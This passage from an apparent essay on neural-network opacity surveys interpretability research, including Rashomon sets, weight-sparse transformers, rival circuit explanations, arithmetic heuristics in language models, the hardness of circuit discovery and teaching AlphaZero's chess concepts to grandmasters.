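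Networks that all give perfect answers can also differ inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks that read a string of zeros and ones and track, without error, whether the number of ones so far is odd. The researchers looked for the smallest set of units that carried this information in each network. They copied the units' activations from a run on one string into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed to match the first string. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

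### Whether a simple model is among the good ones

If training could have returned many different models, some of them may be easy to read. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that this is often so. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people give very different accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed it for data that many different models describe about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model f, out of all those under consideration, for which

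loss(f) ≤ loss(best model) + θ

where θ is a small allowance. If the best model is wrong 20% of the time and θ is one percentage point, every model that is wrong at most 21% of the time belongs to the set.

Suppose a model estimates the risk of a heart attack and gives smoking a weight of 1.87. If any weight between 1.6 and 2.4 would be nearly as accurate, a doctor can use 2 and add up the score without a computer. If only weights between 1.86 and 1.88 work, no whole number is accurate enough. The larger the set of good models, the more likely it is to include a simple one, provided that simple models are spread closely enough among the complicated ones. Rudin similarly argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that a large enough region of good complicated curves will usually include a simpler one.

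*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why a task often has many near-best models. Whether a patient has a heart attack depends partly on things that no medical record contains, so even the best model makes many mistakes, and many others do about as well. This noise also makes complicated models unreliable, because they fit chance patterns in the data. Analysts respond by choosing from a simpler class of models, in which a larger share are close to the best.

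Semenova and colleagues examined 52 public data sets, using decision trees of increasing depth for some and increasingly complicated curves for the others. In all 52, as the models became more complex, the error of the best model fell and then levelled off, while good models became a smaller share of those available.

These results concern tables of data and leave open whether the argument holds for photographs or text. Rudin's version requires enough noise and a simple class of models that can approximate the complicated ones. Photographs of cats have little noise of this kind, since people could tell them from dogs almost perfectly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb from Semenova and colleagues that the Rashomon set is probably large if very different learning methods score about the same. On cats and dogs, a neural network did far better than Golle's earlier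 classifier. The two had different training data, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that a simple model would be good enough. Neither do the 50 copies of ResNet-50, because they are all equally large.

The argument looks more promising for unspecifiable tasks with noisy answers. For example, people disagree about which jokes are funny, so a short list of rules might predict a panel's ratings nearly as well as a large network. Someone would still have to find the rules, and Semenova and colleagues note that searching for the best simple model can be computationally very hard.

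### The same skull drawn in two ways

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by looking at 15 at a time and choosing the parents of the next batch. A small network produced each picture by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour. Visitors followed whatever looked interesting, and one line of pictures led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

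Because the input is a position, researchers can also display each neuron's output as a picture. In the bred network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different neurons handle features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing one weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only in the last layer. Most of its neurons show irregular patches, and changing a weight distorts the skull in ways that make no visual sense.

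Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. "Fractured" means that separate parts of the network do what one part could do, such as drawing each side of the face. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that large models have the same problem. Their evidence includes GPT-3, an early language model, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese.

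Later findings about language models are more mixed. Llama uses shared neurons for clock and calendar sums, and Claude uses shared features for opposites, which suggests that at least some of their mechanisms are unified. Drawing the skull is also a tiny task, and breeding pictures without a goal would not produce a network that recognises cats. But the two skull networks give the same output for every pixel, so the difference in readability must come from how they were made rather than what they do.

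A tidy network may have practical advantages too. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the function that turns negative numbers positive and leaves the rest alone. A hand-built network can compute it as

|x| = k · (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), with k = 1

so that a change to k changes the slope on both sides. Networks trained from scratch usually have no such shared weight. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained both kinds on positive numbers only, towards a slightly different slope and back again. The hand-built networks remained much more accurate on negative numbers. In further experiments, an added training goal made new networks copy a tidy representation, and they forgot less as well. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries to make training favour regular patterns without a tidy network to copy.

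### Networks trained to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had very few connections.

The models learned to continue computer code. To measure how readable the models were, the researchers chose 20 simple tasks and, for each, removed as much of the model as they could without making it much worse at the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

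One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task needs only nine connections. Near the input, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

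Another circuit keeps track of brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens the average is only 0.02. So the researchers predicted that the model would lose track of brackets in long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so a readable network can help people understand one that is harder to read.

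For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model worse. A larger model can make up for some of this loss, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of equal ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge a year later. For models within that limit, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

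A programmer could easily handle all 20 tasks, and the researchers chose three circuits to study by hand because those circuits looked simple. The experiment therefore shows that how a network is trained affects how readable it is, but not that a readable network could do everything a leading model does. Gao and colleagues think more capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

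### Eighty-five circuits in one tiny network

Even a readable network may have more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could check a huge number of candidates. One network had two middle layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this:

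- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies to find out which steps the network used.

The first strategy was to look for circuits and then interpret them. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical steps. The second strategy was to start from an algorithm and look for its steps in the network. Using just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 sets of neurons and activation ranges that matched perfectly, even when they intervened on the neurons, and each algorithm had some of these matches.

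Bigger networks had more explanations. When the researchers increased the middle layers from two neurons to five, the median number found by the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons.

"Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation can easily fit all of them. Language models take far more varied inputs, but the problem remains. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

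### Maps that make any algorithm fit

To look for an algorithm in a network, researchers need a map that connects the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. Most use linear maps, in which each step corresponds to certain directions in the activations. Some information in networks does not seem to be stored this way, so researchers may want to allow more complicated maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then under a few assumptions every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that does the task. This can make the search for a matching algorithm meaningless. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, which lets the map work like a codebook. Someone could decode a telephone directory into *Hamlet* with a codebook written for the purpose,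 but the play would come from the codebook.

The researchers demonstrated this on the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, using language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A sufficiently complicated map still made the models match the algorithm 100% of the time, because the map itself had learned the task. But the map failed on names it had not seen in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had been fully trained.

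A perfect match between an explanation and a network is therefore weak evidence for the explanation if researchers trained a powerful map to produce the match. This objection applies less to the experiments that replaced Claude's representation of a spider with that of an ant, because they used linear directions that the researchers had not fitted to questions about legs.

### The dispute over shuffles

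Researchers have also proposed rival explanations in practice. Five cards can be shuffled into 120 orders, and any two shuffles in a row have the same effect as a single shuffle. These 120 shuffles form a permutation group. Several teams trained small networks to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle with the same effect. The task resembles addition on a clock, except that the order of the two shuffles matters.

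Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). The network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and combines two shuffles by multiplying their matrices. It then compares the result with each possible answer c:

score for c = trace(M(a) · M(b) · M(c)⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal, and it is highest when c is the right answer. On a clock, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case. This explanation accounted for 95 to 98% of the variance in the scores of networks that add on a 113-hour clock, but only 59% in one of the networks trained on shuffles of five items.

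Stander and colleagues studied similar networks in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and argued instead that the networks sort shuffles into families called cosets. One coset contains the 24 shuffles that move the first card to third place. If the first shuffle moves a card from first place to third and the second moves it from third to fifth, the combined shuffle moves it from first to fifth. Enough facts like this identify the answer, so the network never has to multiply matrices.

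Wu and colleagues then found structure that both explanations had missed. The networks' weights contain small sets of vectors, and the matrices from the first explanation rearrange the vectors within each set. Each vector in a set corresponds to one of the cosets from the second explanation, so the two teams had each described part of the same mechanism. Using the combined account, Wu and colleagues could also prove that many of their networks were accurate, but they could not prove it for all of them.

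### Choosing between explanations

The shuffles suggest that researchers can settle some disputes by looking more closely. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example in their paper on the dead salmon. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit with only A or only B gives the right output for every input. But if a researcher sets A to 0 while the input is 1, the network still outputs 1 because of B, whereas the circuit with only A outputs 0. Changing single neurons in this way shows that the network uses both.

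Stricter tests take more work. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, the number of experiments needed to confirm a claim about a circuit grew with the inverse square of the difference to be detected, so detecting a difference ten times smaller took about 100 times as many. Researchers also have to agree on which tests to use. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports opposite conclusions about the same neurons, depending on whether their activations were set to zero or replaced with activations from other inputs.

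Simplicity is more useful for limiting the map between a network and an algorithm, since it rules out codebooks, than for choosing between explanations. The common suggestion to prefer the simplest explanation would be a mistake in the example with two neurons, because the circuits with only A and only B are equally simple, and both are simpler than the correct account.

Perhaps researchers should not expect a single correct explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that a biologist can describe a nerve cell as firing or as opening and closing channels in its membrane. Both descriptions are true, and which one is more useful depends on the purpose. The network itself may also do something in several ways at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports several circuits in Llama-2 7B that produce the same answer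 in parallel.

This does not cover every case. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail, and many of these contradicted each other about what a given neuron does. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also found that alternative circuits for the same behaviour were not interchangeable.

None of this supports the third premise of the opacity argument, that people cannot grasp the rules. Anyone can understand both formulas for "exclusive or", and the difficulty is finding out which one the network uses. If two explanations make the same predictions about every change to the inputs and the network's parts, a person who knows either one can answer all of Beisbart's "what if" questions. If their predictions differ, some experiment can distinguish them.

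But finding that experiment may be impractical. *Same behavior, different mechanism* tested all 16,384 combinations of 14 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The full model has 144 heads, which have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations.

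## Whether what a network knows is too much to understand

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, yet its attention heads alone have more combinations than anyone could test. Numbers like this support a separate argument for opacity, which does not depend on how hard a task is to specify. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and that students learn to understand those lines. Training then gives the network millions of weights, and nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog. Their reasoning comes down to this:

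1. People understand a system only if they have a compact description of it.
2. A network that copes with a complicated world has to hold a great deal of information that nobody can compress.
3. A description that leaves out most of this information will not work, meaning that it will do the task much worse than the network does.

Therefore, people can understand the recipe for training such a network, but not the trained network.

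Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the same is true of the brain, and advise neuroscientists to study how it learns. But they acknowledge that many things that once seemed impossible turned out to be possible, and that understanding a trained image network may be one of them.

### Three rules for tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go needs so many rules that nobody knows the number. A player who has learned any small set of them could still improve a lot by learning the rest. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, mostly without success.

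Go has an exact definition of winning, so this argument also applies to tasks that people can specify. It fits Søgaard's finding that size alone is enough to make a model hard to follow.

The enormous number of possible Go games, which Lillicrap and Kording also mention, does not show that good play needs many rules. In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With enough heaps, Nim allows more games than Go. Yet a player can win whenever winning is possible by following one short rule, which is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave the opponent with an even number of 1s in every column. Go players have not found such a rule in centuries, which is better evidence that good play needs many rules.

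### Information from the world

Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No general principle yields these facts, so people have to learn them one at a time. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know roughly 30,000 kinds of object, and suggest that people may know megabytes about each. A network that performs as well as people would need similar knowledge.

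Attempts to shrink networks seem to support this. As of 2019, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even these smaller versions were unreadable. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) is more hopeful. It cites a study in which researchers could guess up to 95% of a model's weights from the other 5%, which suggests that shorter descriptions exist. But it calls the training data "undeniably non-compact" and only asks whether a statistical summary might replace them.

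Go does not fit the premise about information from the world. AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. In principle, the rules of Go, the training program and the starting point for its random numbers determine all its weights. Anyone with enough computing power could reproduce the network from this short description, but the description does not explain why the network rates one move above another.

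A description can therefore be short and still useless for understanding. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, borrow a better test from the physicist Richard Feynman, by which people understand a theory if they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. Engineers, for example, can say a lot about how a fluid will flow before they simulate it. Someone who has to run AlphaGo Zero to find out anything about its play fails this test. Nobody has a short description of the network that would let them pass, but the amount of information in the weights cannot rule one out.

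### Many small rules for arithmetic

There is a short, well-known method for adding and subtracting. If language models use many small rules instead, then a network can learn a task without learning its compact solution.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found this in four language models. They gave the models problems such as 226 − 68 and replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a different problem. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last token, and MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit's faithfulness was 96%, measured by the score for the right answer.

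About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough for each of the four basic operations. Most of them followed simple patterns. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the result left a certain remainder after division by 5.

Each rule only nudges the scores, but together they can single out an answer. Suppose four rules apply to 226 − 68:

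- The result is between 150 and 180.
- The result is between 140 and 165.
- The result is even.
- The result leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

Only 158 fits all four.

A program sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types like these. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that type covers by about 29 percentage points, from an average of 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave the right answer slightly less support in total. The researchers had suspected that the model makes mistakes when too few rules apply.

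Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than following a proper algorithm or memorising individual sums. In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng et al. take a similar view of multiplication, which they think models learn as a series of shortcuts, starting with the easiest. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) notes that a single neuron may take part in several heuristics, which would make a list of the heuristics harder to use.

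Later experiments suggest that many of these rules are parts of a more orderly structure. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. While a model was computing 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of its units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the groups are separate, the answer should change to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the expected answer in 51% of trials for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

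None of these sums involved carrying, which the model seems to handle elsewhere. The groups were also large, together containing about 60% of the neurons in a typical layer. But in a small informal check, Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for results between 900 and 999 in the hundreds group and a neuron for even results in the units group, so a rule that looks isolated may be part of a digit-by-digit method.

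*Arithmetic in the Wild* traces most of one layer's contribution to addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons. They fall into groups whose activations repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, much like the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. Switching off these neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off the other 99.8% of the layer's neurons reduced it only to 86%. Two of the 28 distinguish odd results from even ones, and without them the model shifted some probability to the numbers next to the right answer.

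One of the small rules, "the result is even", is also a step in a method that can be described in a paragraph. The comparison with Nikankin and colleagues is inexact, because they studied 16 layers of a slightly different model and three more operations. Still, researchers who study a short method one neuron at a time can end up with a long list of rules.

### Whether understanding has to be compact

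An operating system can have tens of millions of lines of code, and no programmer keeps them all in mind. Programmers can understand it in parts because each part exchanges only certain kinds of information with the others. Similarly, a reader can follow an encyclopaedia's article on balloons without reading the one on bridges.

Much of what Lillicrap and Kording call incompressible may be a store of facts, like the numbers in a telephone directory. People can understand how a directory works without learning any of the numbers. If a network looks up facts about balloons, bridges and landmarks in the same way, a short explanation of how it does so could be complete even though the list of facts is very long. Lillicrap and Kording also separate principles from data, but by principles they mean the network's layout, the loss function and the learning rule, which all describe how the network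 is trained. There may be further principles in how the trained network works.

Go is a harder case because its long tail consists of judgements about positions. A player who set these aside as mere data would have little left to explain.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, object that explaining a system piece by piece does not show how it works as a whole, which people need to know to judge whether it is safe. The objection is more serious the more the pieces affect one another. The digit groups in Llama seem fairly independent. But when researchers switched off the three heads in GPT-2 small that normally supply the right name, other heads took over, and no one could have predicted this from a description of those three heads.

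### The comparison with a gas

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody could list their positions. Physicists can still predict how the air as a whole will behave, using the approximate law

pV = NkT

where p is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, k a constant and T the temperature. Halving the volume at the same temperature doubles the pressure, whatever the individual molecules do. Many neuroscientists hope for similar laws of the brain.

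Lillicrap and Kording answer that gas molecules are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry the effects of everything that has happened since birth. Their answer also applies to trained networks, because swapping two weights can change a network's output.

They accept that rough models can be useful, such as for predicting eye movements, but maintain that no compact model could do what the brain does in a complicated world. This is a demanding standard for an explanation, since people can often explain how a thing works without being able to build one. Gao and Ganguli ask instead for a series of models with different amounts of detail, each predicting some important aspects of behaviour. Such models would also show which details matter.

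A rough model may fail on unusual cases, as the simple formula for a pendulum fails on large swings.

### The case against taking networks apart

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott write that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while people want an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation were possible, engineers could probably replace the model with something much simpler. They emphasize that much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases that no simple rule gets right, and that these cases are often the dangerous ones.

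It is odd to limit an explanation to a paragraph, since people can understand much longer ones. Medical students read several textbooks, and a 500-page textbook contains about a megabyte of text. A short explanation also need not be able to replace the model, just as someone can understand how a phone directory works without knowing the numbers in it. Unusual cases are a harder problem, because an explanation that is right for 99% of inputs may be wrong for exactly the ones people worry about. A longer explanation helps only if it covers those inputs.

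Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record:

- Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a network's decision. Some barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values.
- A team at Google DeepMind spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The parts they identified did worse after a slight change to the format of the question.
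- Sparse autoencoders detected harmful intent in users' messages less well than a simple baseline.

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns so far "roughly nonexistent". Some of their evidence is now out of date. For example, the 2026 studies of neurons partly contradict their complaint that neurons often respond to unrelated things. They also recommend studying patterns across many neurons, an approach they have used to make models more honest. If this works, people can understand something about large networks, so their case is mainly against starting from the smallest parts.

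Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to sceptics in general. Potts argues that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that networks should be easier to understand because people built them and they are closed and deterministic. But having full access to a network does not make the explanation of it any shorter. Potts's defence of the field's record is stronger. In 2013, for example, researchers used a method for tracing a network's decisions to build a leading image classifier. Potts concedes, however, that interpretability has done little for safety so far.

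Researchers disagree about what interpretability should aim for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team explains why it moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which it can measure progress. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of understanding networks fully and points out that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that pass strict tests. The DeepMind team's choice rests on where effort will produce results soonest, so it is little evidence about whether full understanding is possible.

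### How hard it is to find a circuit

A short explanation is no use if nobody can find it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham examined how quickly the search gets harder as networks grow. One task is to find the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network. Trying every candidate circuit soon becomes impractical, because each additional neuron doubles the number of candidates.

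Adolfi and colleagues proved that many such tasks are NP-hard. A method that quickly solved every case of an NP-hard task would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Many of the tasks remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

These results concern the worst case. Proofs of this kind usually construct artificial networks that encode a logic puzzle, and training may never produce anything like them. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a certain three-neuron network can fit a set of examples. Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of weights, because good weights are enough. Researchers may likewise manage with a good circuit that is not the smallest.

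Adolfi and colleagues also found a fast method for the more modest task of finding a working circuit with at least one neuron that it cannot work without, but such a circuit may contain many neurons that do not matter.

NP-hardness also limits machines as much as people. It applies only to finding a circuit, which may be easy to understand once someone has drawn it, even if the search took years.

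*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that month. The hypothesis was the conjecture that every method for solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Some hardness results in computer science lost their support as a result, but the NP-hardness of finding circuits never depended on the hypothesis. To conclude that no fast method for finding them exists, we need only assume that P and NP differ, which is still an open question.

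Assuming that two other classes of problems, FPT and W[1], differ, Adolfi and colleagues also showed that some tasks remain hard even when certain features of the network or circuit are small. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that the classes differ, so its refutation removes one reason to believe they do but does not show that they are the same.

### Whether striking behaviour always has a reason

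Hendrycks and Hiscott say nobody has shown that AI systems reason by steps people could grasp. The Alignment Research Center has tried to state a weaker assumption precisely enough for mathematicians to prove or refute it. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is probably a reason for it.

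Neyman's version is about logic circuits, which are fixed sequences of operations on zeros and ones. Each circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits and is reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. The question is whether at least one input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

Suppose n is 10. Then 2²⁰ inputs, or about a million, end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of their outputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. The chance that none does is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. If none does, the circuit almost certainly has some special structure that prevents it.

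The conjecture is that a single fast checking program V exists with these properties:

- For every circuit C with no such output, there is a piece of advice π, of reasonable length, for which V(C, π) = 1, meaning that V accepts.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice plays the part of an explanation. It can be weaker than a proof, because V may be wrong about a few circuits.

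If the conjecture is true, this kind of striking behaviour always has a reason that a computer can check. Extending the principle to neural networks would be a further step, and would mean that their successes have checkable reasons too. People might still be unable to understand those reasons. "Reasonable length" means that the advice grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, so it could be longer than the circuit itself. The conjecture also does not provide a way to find the advice.

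### Explanations written by machines

AI systems can write much of the explanation. Tigges and colleagues, for example, had agents describe the neurons of a language model. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons in its MLP layers. At 20 words each, the descriptions would total about nine million words, which a person could read in 15 weeks of full-time work. The reader would know roughly what every neuron does, but not how the neurons work together. Describing leading models would take far more words.

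Lillicrap and Kording consider the possibility that future AI systems will understand networks that people never can. An explanation that only a machine can follow might still be valuable, because the machine could use it to prove that a network never does some harmful thing. The network would still be opaque to people, but they would have good grounds to trust it, as they trust the computer proof of the four-colour theorem.

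An explanation too long to read in full can still be useful if people can consult only the parts they need. Someone who asks why a network classified a photograph as a cat needs only the parts that bear on that answer. How much a network has learned therefore matters less than how much of it goes into one answer. That amount can still be large, as the neuron counts for the Gemma 3 models showed.

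Even a short extract may not be enough for understanding. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* points out that a list of the heuristics behind one answer does not necessarily show what the model would do with a different input. By Beisbart's standard, someone with only such a list would not understand the answer, because they could not reason about changed cases. They could reason about such cases if the same few mechanisms recurred, as the 28 neurons in Llama do in sums, months, weekdays and hours.

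## Whether people can learn new concepts from a trained system

An explanation of a network can be short enough to read and still mean nothing to its readers. Suppose researchers had a complete circuit diagram of a network that plays chess, and one important neuron responded to a set of positions in which no chess player could see a common feature. The researchers could trace every connection to and from that neuron without knowing what it stands for. The last defence of the opacity argument's third premise is that people cannot grasp a network's rules because the rules involve concepts people lack.

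In *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (2017), Rafael Alvarado and Paul Humphreys developed the idea of representational opacity, which concerns what a system's internal states stand for. The strongest version of this worry is that some representations will always be unknowable to people.

This worry supports the premise only if people could never acquire the missing concepts. Chess is a good test of whether people can learn such concepts from a network, because computers play it better than any person and centuries of human play give a fair idea of what people already know.

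### Familiar and unfamiliar concepts in chess networks

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that many human chess concepts could nevertheless be read from its activations. A system can therefore learn familiar concepts without human examples.

Human concepts overlap only partly with those a trained system uses. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65% in its deeper ones. They call what they found in the deeper layers "alien representations". Their test covers only concepts people already have,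 so the lower accuracy suggests that the deeper layers represent something else, but it does not imply that people could never learn it.

### How researchers extracted AlphaZero's concepts

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

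AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that explain a plan, so they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered. They represented a concept as a list of numbers v, one for each neuron in a layer, and required that

v · z⁺(t) > v · z⁻(t) at every step t

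where z⁺(t) stands for the layer's activations after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻(t) for those after t moves of a worse one. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, with activations of 2, 1 and 3 in the preferred continuation and 2, 4 and 1 in the worse one. The list (0, 0, 1) gives 3 for the preferred continuation and 1 for the worse one, so it meets the condition. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Many lists can satisfy one comparison, so the researchers added worse continuations that branched off at later moves, and they favoured lists of mostly zeros.

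They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. This made them more likely to find something AlphaZero had learned late and with difficulty.

Most of the resulting candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. For each concept, they collected example positions and chose as the "student" an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Students learned much more from a concept's own examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

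The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's list of numbers from the main patterns in the network's activations, first using positions from grandmasters' games and then using positions from AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many patterns they used. This filter removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

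The novelty score compares games, so it reflects what grandmasters have played, not everything they could think of or understand. A concept can therefore score as new even if it combines ideas that every strong player knows.

### Teaching four grandmasters

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

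| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

With so few players and puzzles, a handful of easier puzzles in the last round could account for much of the gain, though the researchers divided the puzzles between the rounds at random. All four players also saw AlphaZero's continuations, so we can't tell how much they would have improved through practice alone. Schut and colleagues note that the players may have just learned to look for stranger moves, but they think this is less likely with players who search for unusual ideas all the time. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to settle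 this, as a similar comparison did for the artificial students. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

### A rule or a skill

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, where it provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, then retreats to e3. The pawn move weakens the position of Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks pointless. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six. White comes out better, but would be lost if the pawn were not on h6.

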